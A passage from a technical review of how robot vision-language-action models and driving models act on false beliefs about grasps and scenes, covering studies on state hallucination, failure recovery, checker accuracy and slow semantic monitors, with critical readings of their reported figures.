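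The robot carries out each chunk of commands before the network receives new images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, tested models that issued eight commands at a time, at 20 commands per second, so the network received new images every 0.4 seconds. That interval explains a short delay in reacting, but not a whole trip to the plate. If the trip takes four seconds, the network receives about ten new sets of images on the way, all showing an empty gripper.

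A better explanation is the training data, which Landeg and Tambe note consist mainly of successful demonstrations. In these demonstrations, a gripper that has just closed beside a bowl is almost always holding it, and the next movement is up and towards the plate. A network can therefore reproduce the demonstrations from the arm's position alone, without using the part of the image that shows the bowl. Many VLAs also receive no earlier images and keep no record of whether a grasp succeeded, so they would have to work out again at every query whether the gripper is holding anything.

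### Closing on air

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use "state hallucination" for a VLA that acts as if it had achieved a physical result when it had not. They define one type for each stage of moving an object:

- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the object. A grasp that touches the object but slips does not count.
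- In a transport hallucination, the gripper stays closed after a failed grasp of either kind and moves towards the destination without the object.
- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination although it is not holding the object.

A grasp hallucination alone is an ordinary error, because there is no evidence of the miss until the gripper has closed. It becomes a persistent false belief if the robot then moves toward the plate.

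To compare good and bad runs, Lee and colleagues first looked at the networks' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the commands. In their examples, the weights were concentrated on the gripper and the target object just before a successful grasp, while more of the weight fell on the background before a hallucinated one. They show individual runs and no averages, so this comparison is only suggestive.

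They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Here it used 100 of 4,096 features for each patch of the image. A single feature tends to respond to something more specific than a single activation does, so researchers can more easily link it to an event. For each feature and each region of the image, such as the gripper, they recorded the highest activation in each run and calculated a score:

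score = average in hallucinated failures − ½ × (average in clean successes + average in other failures)

If a feature averages 0.8 in hallucinated failures, 0.1 in clean successes and 0.3 in other failures, its score is 0.6. Including the other failures matters because failed runs usually last longer, which gives any feature more chances to reach a high value. The highest-scoring features became active around the moment of the hallucination and stayed weak in successful runs.

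Their repair, SOUL, takes the five highest-scoring pairs of feature and region, and five pairs associated with success. It trains a small set of added weights to weaken the hallucination features and strengthen the success features. On average, SOUL cut the hallucination rate by 21.7 percentage points and raised task success by 22.1 points across tests in simulation and on a real robot arm. The table gives the simulated results for two widely used open models. LIBERO-Plus is a set of tabletop tasks with altered lighting, backgrounds and camera angles, and RoboCasa simulates kitchens.

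| Share of runs | OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus, before → after | π0.5 on RoboCasa, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp hallucination | 70% → 44% | 39.0% → 22.9% |
| Transport hallucination | 38% → 20% | 7.6% → 3.8% |
| Place hallucination | 16% → 6% | 1.9% → 0% |
| Task completed | 26% → 58% | 41.9% → 54.3% |

Before the SOUL repair, π0.5 closed its gripper on air in 39% of runs, but at most a fifth of those runs went on to a transport hallucination. For OpenVLA, at most 54% of the runs that closed on air did so. A headline hallucination rate therefore overstates how often a robot persists in the error. SOUL preserved 89% of the behaviour that had been correct before, so roughly one in nine previously correct cases got worse.

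### Do the features cause the behaviour?

A feature that becomes active during a hallucination might cause it, or might just respond to the sight of an empty gripper in mid-air. SOUL offers some evidence that the features cause hallucinations, because its training objective refers only to the features, not the motor commands. When Lee and colleagues weakened the hallucination features without strengthening the success features, the average hallucination rate in simulation fell from 55.0% to 36.8%, compared with 33.5% for the full method. The choice of features also mattered, since the rate fell only to 45.8% when they selected features from averages over the whole image instead of particular regions.

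This isn't conclusive, because the retraining changes weights that affect many other activations. The network may have learned to use the image better, which then weakened the features. Lee and colleagues compared SOUL with only one other form of retraining, which pushed the model away from its failed actions and reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero. They did not test randomly chosen features. A more direct test would be to activate a hallucination feature during a successful run, without retraining, and check whether the gripper closes too early.

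### A false belief or a learned routine?

In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that VLAs often replay a memorised movement even while the network still holds good information about where the object is. They trained a probe to read object positions from the activations of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. In 300 simulated runs with rearranged objects, they compared the probe's estimate with where the gripper first closed.

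| Average distance from the object | Probe's estimate | Gripper when it first closed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed runs | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In the failed runs, the activations contained a much more accurate position than the one the arm went to. But that position was still off by 10 cm, which is more than the width of most mugs and three times the error in successful runs. The position information was therefore worse in the failures too, so the figures don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the fault lies exclusively in the part of the network that produces the commands.

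If the model's commands follow a memorised path regardless of what the images show, the network doesn't have to represent "the bowl is in the gripper". We can still call this a false belief in a functional sense, because the commands only make sense if the gripper holds the bowl. But calling it a belief does little to show how to fix the problem, because correcting an internal estimate won't help if the commands don't depend on it.

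An experiment could settle whether a given model acts on a belief about what it is holding. Researchers would find the activations that distinguish a full gripper from an empty one, then switch them to "empty" when the robot was halfway through carrying a bowl to a plate. If the robot went back for the bowl, its commands would depend on an estimate that can be called a belief, whereas if it carried on to the plate, it would be repeating a sequence of movements.

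### Starting from a failure

Standard tests start with every object in place, so they reveal little about recovery. Liu and colleagues built a test from models' own failures. They ran six models, without disturbing anything, on 130 tasks from LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. A vision-language model located the moment when each failed run went wrong, and the researchers took the positions of the robot and objects at that moment from the simulator. This gave 2,178 starting scenes.

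Each test restores one of these scenes, shifts loose objects by up to 2 cm and gives the model 26 seconds to finish the original task. The gripper starts open in half the trials and closed in the rest. GR00T-N1.5 completed 86.5% of ordinary LIBERO tasks but only 17.8% when it started from a failure. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% and 23.0%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues tested four VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, GR00T-N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT) and two models built on video generators (Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy). The table shows the range of their average success rates for each kind of recovery needed.

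| What the robot has to do | Success rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Repeat the failed action | 15–48% |
| Adapt the action to an object that has moved | 15–26% |
| Restore an object first, such as a displaced bowl | 10–16% |
| Clear away something that blocks the task | 0–5% |

The scores of individual models may not be fully reliable. On the largest group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's four scores are identical to π0's, which may be a copying error.

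Even when the robot only had to try again, every model failed more than half the time. The models may have overlooked the first failure, but the arm also starts in an unusual position, often with a closed gripper, so a model could recognise the failure and still lack a suitable movement. The videos give more direct evidence of overlooked failures. In one run, the robot missed a black bowl and moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, it was supposed to open a drawer but made a placing movement near a plate without effective contact with the drawer. Liu and colleagues present these as representative cases but don't count how often they occur.

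Adding images from before the failure to the models' input raised recovery slightly, from 17.8% to 18.9% for GR00T-N1.5 and from 23.0% to 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. The gain would probably be larger if missing memory were the main problem.

### Repairs and what they gain

Three groups have tried to make existing VLAs recover or avoid failures.

ProbeAct leaves the network unchanged and adds a check after each grasp. The grasp has failed if the gripper has closed completely, with nothing between its fingers, or if the arm has risen but the probe's estimate of the object's position has not. After the first failure, the software pushes the arm back and lets the VLA try again. After a second failure in the same place, it keeps the arm out of that area until the arm gets close to the object or places it.

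Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack adds a small network that reads the VLA's activations and predicts whether the whole run will fail. When the predicted probability passes a threshold, the robot reverses its recent movements, reopening the gripper if it has just closed, and the VLA starts again from there. Objects the robot has knocked over stay where they are.

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two action generators, one trained on successful runs and one on failed runs. The software steers each new chunk of actions away from the failure generator's prediction. The strength of the steering is α × (1 − cos θ), where α is a constant and θ is the angle between the two generators' predictions. While the arm is still approaching the object, successful and failed runs look alike, so θ is near zero and the steering is weak. The steering gets stronger when the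 predictions diverge.

| Method | Model and test | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeAct | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 69.6% | 74.1% |
| Backtrack | SmolVLA, long LIBERO tasks | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Backtrack | π0.5, long LIBERO tasks | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Backtrack | π0-FAST, long LIBERO tasks | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Training on failures | π0.5, average of five simulated tasks | 56.0% | 80.3% |
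| Steering only | π0.5, picking up a cube with a real arm | 50% | 92% |

Zheng and colleagues also had a motion planner correct failed runs, and they added the corrected runs to the successful demonstrations. This alone raised the average success rate in simulation from 56.0% to 70.0%, and the second generator with its steering added the rest of the gain from training on failures. In the real test, they ran the same trained model for 50 trials with the steering on and 50 with it off. They measured only success, so the robot may have missed fewer grasps without getting any better at noticing a miss.

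Backtrack reduced failures on long tasks by 19–48%. Most of the failing robots did not recover on their own, since doubling the time limit raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points. Of 30,000 runs with Backtrack, only 29 failed without triggering it. However, Landeg and Tambe trained it on the outcome of whole runs, so it may partly have learned which tasks are hard, and this result doesn't show that it recognises failed steps.

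Intervening can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. On one group of easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of the successes would lose more runs than rescuing every failure would gain. On the long tasks, a version of Backtrack with a lower threshold and longer retreats reduced π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points. ProbeAct may also spoil some runs. In one group of 2,591 tasks, the model completed 1,643 both with and without ProbeAct, failed 724 both ways, and completed 151 only with ProbeAct. If it completed the remaining 73 only without ProbeAct, the net gain was 78 tasks.

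Training models on examples of recovery has so far done little to improve their success on ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues recorded people steering the robot out of failures 3,184 times and added the recordings to the training data. GR00T-N1.5's recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%.

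### Wrong prediction or wrong action?

Some robot models generate a short video of what should happen next along with the motor commands. Researchers can compare this video with what actually happens to separate two kinds of failure. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) did this in *GreenWAM* for a model that controls a simulated two-armed robot. They reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes and 20 in scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

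In 19 of the 20 failures in familiar scenes, the predicted images correctly showed what would happen, including the bad outcome. For example, the model predicted that the gripper would never release a block, but still issued the commands that led to this. In the changed scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from misreading the scene. Either the predicted images didn't match what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object, as the images had predicted.

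The full set of runs shows a similar pattern. In changed scenes, the success rate fell from 85% in the runs with the most accurate predictions to 27% in those with the least accurate. In familiar scenes it stayed between 86% and 96%, except in the 6% of runs with the largest prediction errors.

A robot could use the difference between the predicted and actual images, which is a kind of innovation, to raise an alarm. The alarm would catch many failures in unfamiliar surroundings but almost none in familiar ones, where the prediction was correct but the action was wrong. To catch the failures in familiar surroundings, the software would have to compare the predicted images with the instruction before the arm moves.

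Replanning more often doesn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues found that recovery got worse as the robot carried out more commands between queries, from 4 up to 32. But when Sidorov and colleagues' robot replanned after 8 steps instead of 16, its success in familiar scenes fell by 14.8 points, possibly because frequent queries make a robot switch between incompatible movements.

### Does a driving model's stated reasoning steer the car?

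Some driving VLAs write out their reasoning before they plan a path. For example, one might write that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk and the car should slow down. If the path depended on this text, engineers could read the car's belief directly and correct it.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the text produced by the model ORION in a driving simulator while leaving the images unchanged. The meaning of the text had little effect on ORION's driving, even though its original text and driving agreed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation. When the researchers inserted text from a moment when ORION had braked, the predicted distance over the next three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 m. It fell by 0.43 m with the same words in random order, and by 0.85 m with only the word "depicts" repeated.

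Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. On an empty road, a false statement about a pedestrian made the car travel 15 m less in about six seconds, and one about another car made it travel 20 m less. The model also produced false statements itself. On an empty suburban road, it mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time. When they placed real obstacles on the road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear, the text's influence on the car depended on how visually prominent the obstacle was.

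Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about four models, including ORION and Alpamayo 1.5, finding only a weak link overall between the stated reasoning and the driving. They erased objects that the reasoning had named, such as a vehicle, from the camera images and had three of the models reason and plan again. They also changed the meaning of each model's reasoning, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on along a clear road, and measured how much the planned path changed. After they subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase, the effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras.

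The two studies can be reconciled. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo in a simulator unlike its training data, which probably made the images less useful to it and the text more influential. For that reason, they treat their effects as upper limits. Small effects could also accumulate in their test, because the car reacted to the text again at every step. The false pedestrian shortened a single two-second prediction by only 0.35 m, which on its own would look minor next to the effect of blanking the cameras.

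## What makes a language-model robot correct itself?

Most methods for making a language-model robot correct a false belief add a step that compares the expected result of an action with sensor readings. This step usually helps in published tests. Its weakness is the model that makes the comparison, because vision-language models often misclassify failed actions as successful.

### From success signals to explanations

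In 2022, the robot planner Inner Monologue added success signals, scene descriptions and human feedback to the language model's prompt (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026, *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*). But a signal that a grasp has failed doesn't identify the cause.

In *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), software turned the images, sounds and gripper readings from a failed run into a written summary. GPT-4 then checked each subgoal against the summary, explained what had gone wrong and used that explanation to plan a fix. In simulation, these plans repaired 79.1% of the failures in carrying out an action and 80.7% of those caused by a bad plan, compared with 41.9% and 56.1% without the explanation. Sound also helped, because a robot can often hear a dropped object more easily than see it.

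However, the simulated robot had perfect object detection, and every run in the test had failed, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly report a failure in a successful run. The method also worked only after the run had ended. Later systems check while the robot is still working.

### Estimate, verify, update

After finding belief inertia in text-based household tasks, Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update. Their agent keeps a short written belief instead of the full history of the task. Suppose it has just tried to pick up a mug and missed. Before choosing its next action, it writes three short texts:

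1. Estimate: what it expects to observe, such as "I should be holding the mug".
2. Verify: how this compares with the observation, such as "The gripper is empty, so the pick-up failed".
3. Update: a new belief, such as "The mug is not in the gripper".

A developer can add these steps through the prompt or train a model to produce them. The table shows some success rates, first on familiar tasks and then on new ones. ReAct is a prompting method in which the model writes its reasoning before each action, and ScienceWorld is a text game about science experiments.

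| Model | Test | Without the three steps | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with ReAct | ALFWorld | 55.7% / 47.6% | 56.4% / 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | ALFWorld | 83.6% / 70.8% | 85.7% / 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | ALFWorld | 65.7% / 50.7% | 70.0% / 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | ScienceWorld | 19.9% / 13.7% | 49.0% / 45.3% |

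For DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct, the gains on ALFWorld were only 0.7 and 2.2 points. The 0.7-point gain amounts to one of ALFWorld's 140 familiar tasks. Across all the tests, the average gain was 3.3 points for the prompted model and 10.4 for the small trained ones. The prompted model probably gained less because a large model using ReAct already reasons about its last result, so the extra steps add little.

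The shorter prompt may also explain some of the gain. In one comparison with ReAct, the method reduced the text processed per task by 26%, mostly by replacing the history with the written belief. Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation. When Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 reflect several times instead of using the method, it produced slightly more reasoning text but completed 46.3% of tasks, compared with 49.8% with the method.

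### Did the model predict the result in advance?

A Kalman filter computes its prediction before it uses the new reading, so the innovation measures the full disagreement between the two. Wang and colleagues also describe their estimate step as a prediction the agent makes before processing the observation, but their formula for this step already includes the new observation as an input. In the prompted version, the model writes all three texts in one response to a prompt that contains the observation.

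The model can therefore adjust its expectation to fit the result. If it has already read that the gripper is empty, it may write that it expects an empty gripper, and the verify step then finds no mismatch. A filter would make the same mistake if it subtracted an already corrected estimate from the reading. With a gain of 0.9, a disagreement of 10 m would then appear as 1 m.

The results of Wang and colleagues' probes are consistent with this concern. When agents had ignored an observation, the estimate step made the belief less wrong, although a prediction based only on the old belief and the action should have repeated the error.

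This weakens the claim that the measured gains come from an independent prediction, but it doesn't cancel the gains. The steps may work mainly by making the model write down what it has observed and what follows from it. Just repeating the observation is not enough, since a version that did this before forming a belief performed worse. The software could make the prediction independent by saving it before the robot moves.

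### Keeping the belief outside the model

*VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does save the prediction in advance, and it keeps the robot's belief in a database outside the language model. The database stores each object's position and uncertainty, how objects relate to one another, the progress of the task, and what the robot is doing, such as "holding the gear".

For each action, the language model submits the facts the action depends on and a predicted result. The software checks those facts against the database, carries out the action and compares the outcome with the prediction. After a pick-up, for example, the object's position should change with the gripper's. If it doesn't, the software restores the earlier record and sends the model a list of the differences.

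The design borrows two ideas from Kalman filters. An object's uncertainty grows while the robot isn't observing it, and the robot looks at an object again before handling it. The language model also rates each observation as high, medium, low or bad, and a "bad" observation gets 1% of the normal weight. This protects the database from blurred images. But if the model wrongly rates a clear image as bad, that image will barely correct a false belief. An innovation gate that rejects correct readings causes the same problem.

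Tang and colleagues tested the system on a real arm that had to insert a gear into an assembly. In some trials they made the part slip, put an obstacle in the way or moved the target. Their system succeeded in 95% of trials, while three alternatives using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never succeeded.

The alternative without a memory consistently treated a dropped part as successfully placed and went on to the next step. In an image, the gripper looks empty whether the robot has placed the part, dropped it or never picked it up. The model lacked information about what the robot had been doing, so this mistake is different from belief inertia.

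The scores of zero probably exaggerate the advantage. One alternative was designed without a way to update an object's location. Tang and colleagues also disturbed only 20 of their 60 trials, so if the zeros cover all 60, the alternatives failed even in the 40 undisturbed trials. In a more useful comparison, only the record of what the robot was doing was removed, and success fell from 95% to 55% over 20 trials.

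The robot often recovered even when its first diagnosis was wrong, because it could diagnose the failure up to five times. Tang and colleagues report that 37% of its diagnoses were correct in one analysis and 69% in another.

An external database also preserves mistakes made by the vision software. If the software merges two red cubes into one block, the database stores one block, and the robot can't follow a later instruction to pick up one of the cubes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't correct such errors itself.

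### When should the robot look again?

A robot can also avoid acting on an old belief by checking it first. In *EGO2WORLD*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a kitchen simulator from annotated cooking videos. The simulator hides the true state from the agent, which records where it believes each object is, the source of that information and when it last observed the object. If the agent needs an object it hasn't observed for more than a set number of steps, it has to go and look before continuing.

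How long a robot should go without rechecking an object's location depends on how likely the object is to move. If a mug has a 1% chance of being moved at each step, the probability that it is still in place falls below 90% after 11 steps. For a heavy table with a 0.01% chance per step, this takes about 1,050 steps. A single limit for both would either leave the mug unchecked for too long or send the robot to check the table needlessly.

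The evidence that memory helps the agent is mixed. Cheng and colleagues report that an agent with memory succeeded in 89% of tasks, compared with 64% for one that reacted only to its latest observations and feedback. But these figures appear to come from different sets of tasks. The agent with memory scored 89.36%, which matches 42 successes out of 47, and no whole number of successes out of the other agent's 92 tasks gives that percentage.

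In a closer comparison on the same 47 tasks, the agent succeeded in 42 with memory and 43 without it, but memory cut the number of requests to the vision model from 3,028 to 1,496. In further tests, Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from memory. These comparisons test the memory as a whole, so they don't show what the rule about old sightings contributes.

### Notes that wait for evidence

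Xu and colleagues use written notes to keep a VLA from starting the next subtask too soon. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction, the current image and the previous note, then writes a new note and the next subtask for the VLA, π0.5, to carry out. The note should record a step as complete only when the image provides evidence for it.

In one task, the robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it down. Without notes, π0.5 went straight from picking up the radio to putting it down. With notes, pressing the button remained its next step after picking up the radio. The table shows the average share of stages the robot completed.

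| Task | π0.5 alone | With written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a radio, simulated | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Sorting one package, simulated | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Sorting four packages, simulated | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| Putting a block on a plate, real arm | 62.5% | 66.3% |

On the real arm, the gain was one more success in 20 trials at each of three stages. Xu and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They also added the notes and the second model at the same time, so some of the gain may come from splitting the task into subtasks.

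The training notes came from expert videos, time-stamped at the start and end of each step. Like a VLA trained on successful demonstrations, the note-writing model can therefore learn the usual order of steps without learning to wait for evidence that each step has worked. Still, after some failed grasps, the real robot recorded that it had not secured the block, reopened its gripper and tried again. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more reliable recovery will require training on failures.

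### A model trained to find failures

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, trained a separate model on failures. To create the examples, they copied a successful simulated run at the start of a step, changed one thing, such as the height of the grasp, and replayed the step, so they knew what caused each failure. Their model, Embodied-Corrector, learned to judge whether a step had achieved its purpose, explain any failure, decide whether to repeat the step or continue, and describe how to do so.

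Embodied-Corrector judged the outcome correctly in 79.6% of navigation steps and 81.2% of manipulation steps, compared with 52.8% and 57.7% for GPT-5.5. It found the cause less often, in 58.2% and 54.6% of cases. The test used different runs from the training data, but Pan and colleagues had created the failures in both sets the same way, which probably favoured their model.

In tests of five tabletop tasks on a real robot arm, adding Embodied-Corrector raised the success rate of π0.5 from 45% to 62% and that of another VLA, LingBot-VLA, from 51% to 70%. Each figure covers 100 attempts. The tests compared the corrector only with the VLAs on their own, so extra attempts and shorter instructions may explain part of the gain. On simple tasks in simulation, the corrector lowered success, possibly because it reworded instructions that the VLA could already follow.

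In another test, GPT-5.5 always wrote the robot's program and one of three models checked the results, which helps separate the quality of the checker from the skill of the planner. The averages below cover ten sets of simulated tasks.

| Model that checked the results | Average success |
|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B, without the corrective training | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.5 itself | 65.2% |
| Embodied-Corrector, a trained version of RynnBrain-8B | 68.9% |

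Pan and colleagues emphasise that Embodied-Corrector scored 13.9 points higher than the untrained checker. It scored only 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 checking its own work, and did worse on two of the ten sets. The untrained checker scored about ten points lower than GPT-5.5 checking itself, so adding a separate checker does not automatically improve results.

Repeating that an action had failed helped little, but feedback that explained the cause raised the success of three small models by 4 to 7 points.

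### How often is the checker wrong?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. Each model had to decide whether the robot had completed its task. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when they could judge the result from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts are touching, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". Longer reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to have longer explanations. Cropping the images to the part that showed the result raised the best model's score by about 2 points.

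Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. The test did not include Embodied-Corrector, but the result suggests its accuracy of about 80% may not carry over to other robots and cameras. The test also left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Checkers also have trouble noticing a mistake when the robot does something close to what it was asked to do. In *I-FailSense* (2025), GPT-4o performed close to chance at detecting runs that didn't match the instruction.

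Suppose a robot fails at 10% of its steps, and the checker detects 65% of failures and accepts 89% of successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 steps.

| | Checker accepts | Checker raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The step succeeded | 801 | 99 |
| The step failed | 35 | 65 |

The checker reduces the number of unnoticed failures from 100 to 35, but 60% of its alarms are false. A false alarm does little harm if the robot responds by looking again from another angle, but it can cause damage if the robot pulls out a part that it had inserted correctly.

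Wrong judgments can also harm training. Pan and colleagues rewarded VLAs for each step that a checker judged complete. The average success rate of the VLA π0 fell from 60.5% to 57.0% with the untrained checker, but rose from 60.5% to 62.0% with Embodied-Corrector.

### When the planner and the checker share a mistake

If the planner and the checker are the same model, they may misread an image in the same way. Suppose the planner misreads 10% of scenes and the checker misses 35% of those errors. If their mistakes are independent, 3.5% of scenes lead to an unnoticed error. If half of the planner's errors come from a weakness that always misleads the checker too, and the checker still misses 35% of the rest, the figure is almost 7%.

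Estimate-Verify-Update carries this risk because one model writes the expectation, the comparison and the new belief. A second model trained on similar images may make some of the same mistakes.

A checker can instead use logical rules. *Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024) describes a system that turns the robot's observations after each action into a list of objects and their relations. Rules then check whether the action failed, and the language model only writes the new plan. In a simulated kitchen, the rules detected every failure in the tested tasks. However, they depend on correct information about the scene and can detect only the kinds of failure someone has written a rule for.

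Physical sensors can provide more independent evidence. ProbeAct checks whether the gripper has closed fully, and VLM-DEWM checks the gripper's width and the forces on the arm. These checks work for grasping and inserting, but they can't detect that the robot has picked up the wrong mug.

### When every reading is right and the scene makes no sense

Language models can detect some errors that a test on innovations can't. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. The camera correctly detects a red octagon, and the octagon's position changes as predicted while the car moves, so all the innovations are small. But the car would be wrong to treat the picture as a real stop sign. A language model can detect this error by using the fact that real stop signs don't normally hang on billboards above a motorway.

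*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested this idea by turning each image into a written description and asking language models whether the scene was normal. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that errors build up when one model describes the image and another interprets it, and proposes using a single vision-language model to do both.

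An odd scene doesn't necessarily mean that the car is behaving badly, since driving past the billboard is correct. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judge the car's action. Their monitor works in two steps:

1. The model watches a short part of the video that ends 2.5 seconds before the clip does, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait.
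2. The model then receives a description of how the car actually moved and applies a fixed rule to decide whether this fits the prediction.

The model makes this prediction before it has access to the outcome, unlike in the estimate step of Wang and colleagues' method. Adejumo and colleagues compared this approach with having the same model judge the whole video at once. They used generated clips because real examples are rare. The car behaved wrongly in 110 of the 235 clips.

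| | Whole video at once | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Wrong behaviour missed | 51 of 110 | 25 of 110 |
| False alarms | 9 of 125 | 15 of 125 |

The monitor was much better at detecting needless reactions than missed hazards. In a version that let people choose where the first video segment ended, it detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as braking for a picture. It detected only 19 of 40 cases of the usually more dangerous error, in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road.

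The rule also treats "continue" and "slow down" as compatible, so the monitor can't flag a car that should have slowed down but didn't. Half of the errors in the version with chosen end points came from one type of scene, a mural, which suggests the results could change considerably with a different mix of scenes.

### A slow planner above a fast controller

That version of Adejumo and colleagues' monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, even on a powerful data-centre chip. At 20 m/s, a car travels 938 m in that time. The monitor could help engineers review recorded drives, but it was too slow to stop a car from driving over the hose.

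The distance travelled during a delay is the speed multiplied by the delay:

| Machine | Speed | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot with a slow planner | 0.5 m/s | 3 s | 1.5 m |
| Car with two checks per second | 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Car with one check per second | 20 m/s | 1 s | 20 m |

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a monitor that runs once or twice a second beside the car's main controller and switches the car to a fail-safe system when it detects a problem with high confidence. If each check takes a full second and a hazard appears just after one has started, only the next check will include it, so a car moving at 20 m/s travels up to 40 m before the monitor produces a result. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs another 29 m to stop.

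Such a monitor can therefore help with a flooded road that is visible from far away, but not with a person who steps out 20 m ahead. The faster controller must be able to brake without waiting for the language model.

The planner's answer also goes out of date during the wait. Tang and colleagues warn that the world may change before their system has checked a decision. In one of their simulated assembly tasks, the robot updated its database about once every eight seconds, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 11 m in that time. The controller should therefore have the capture time of the image each instruction is based on, and repeat quick checks, such as whether the gripper still holds the part, before carrying out the instruction.
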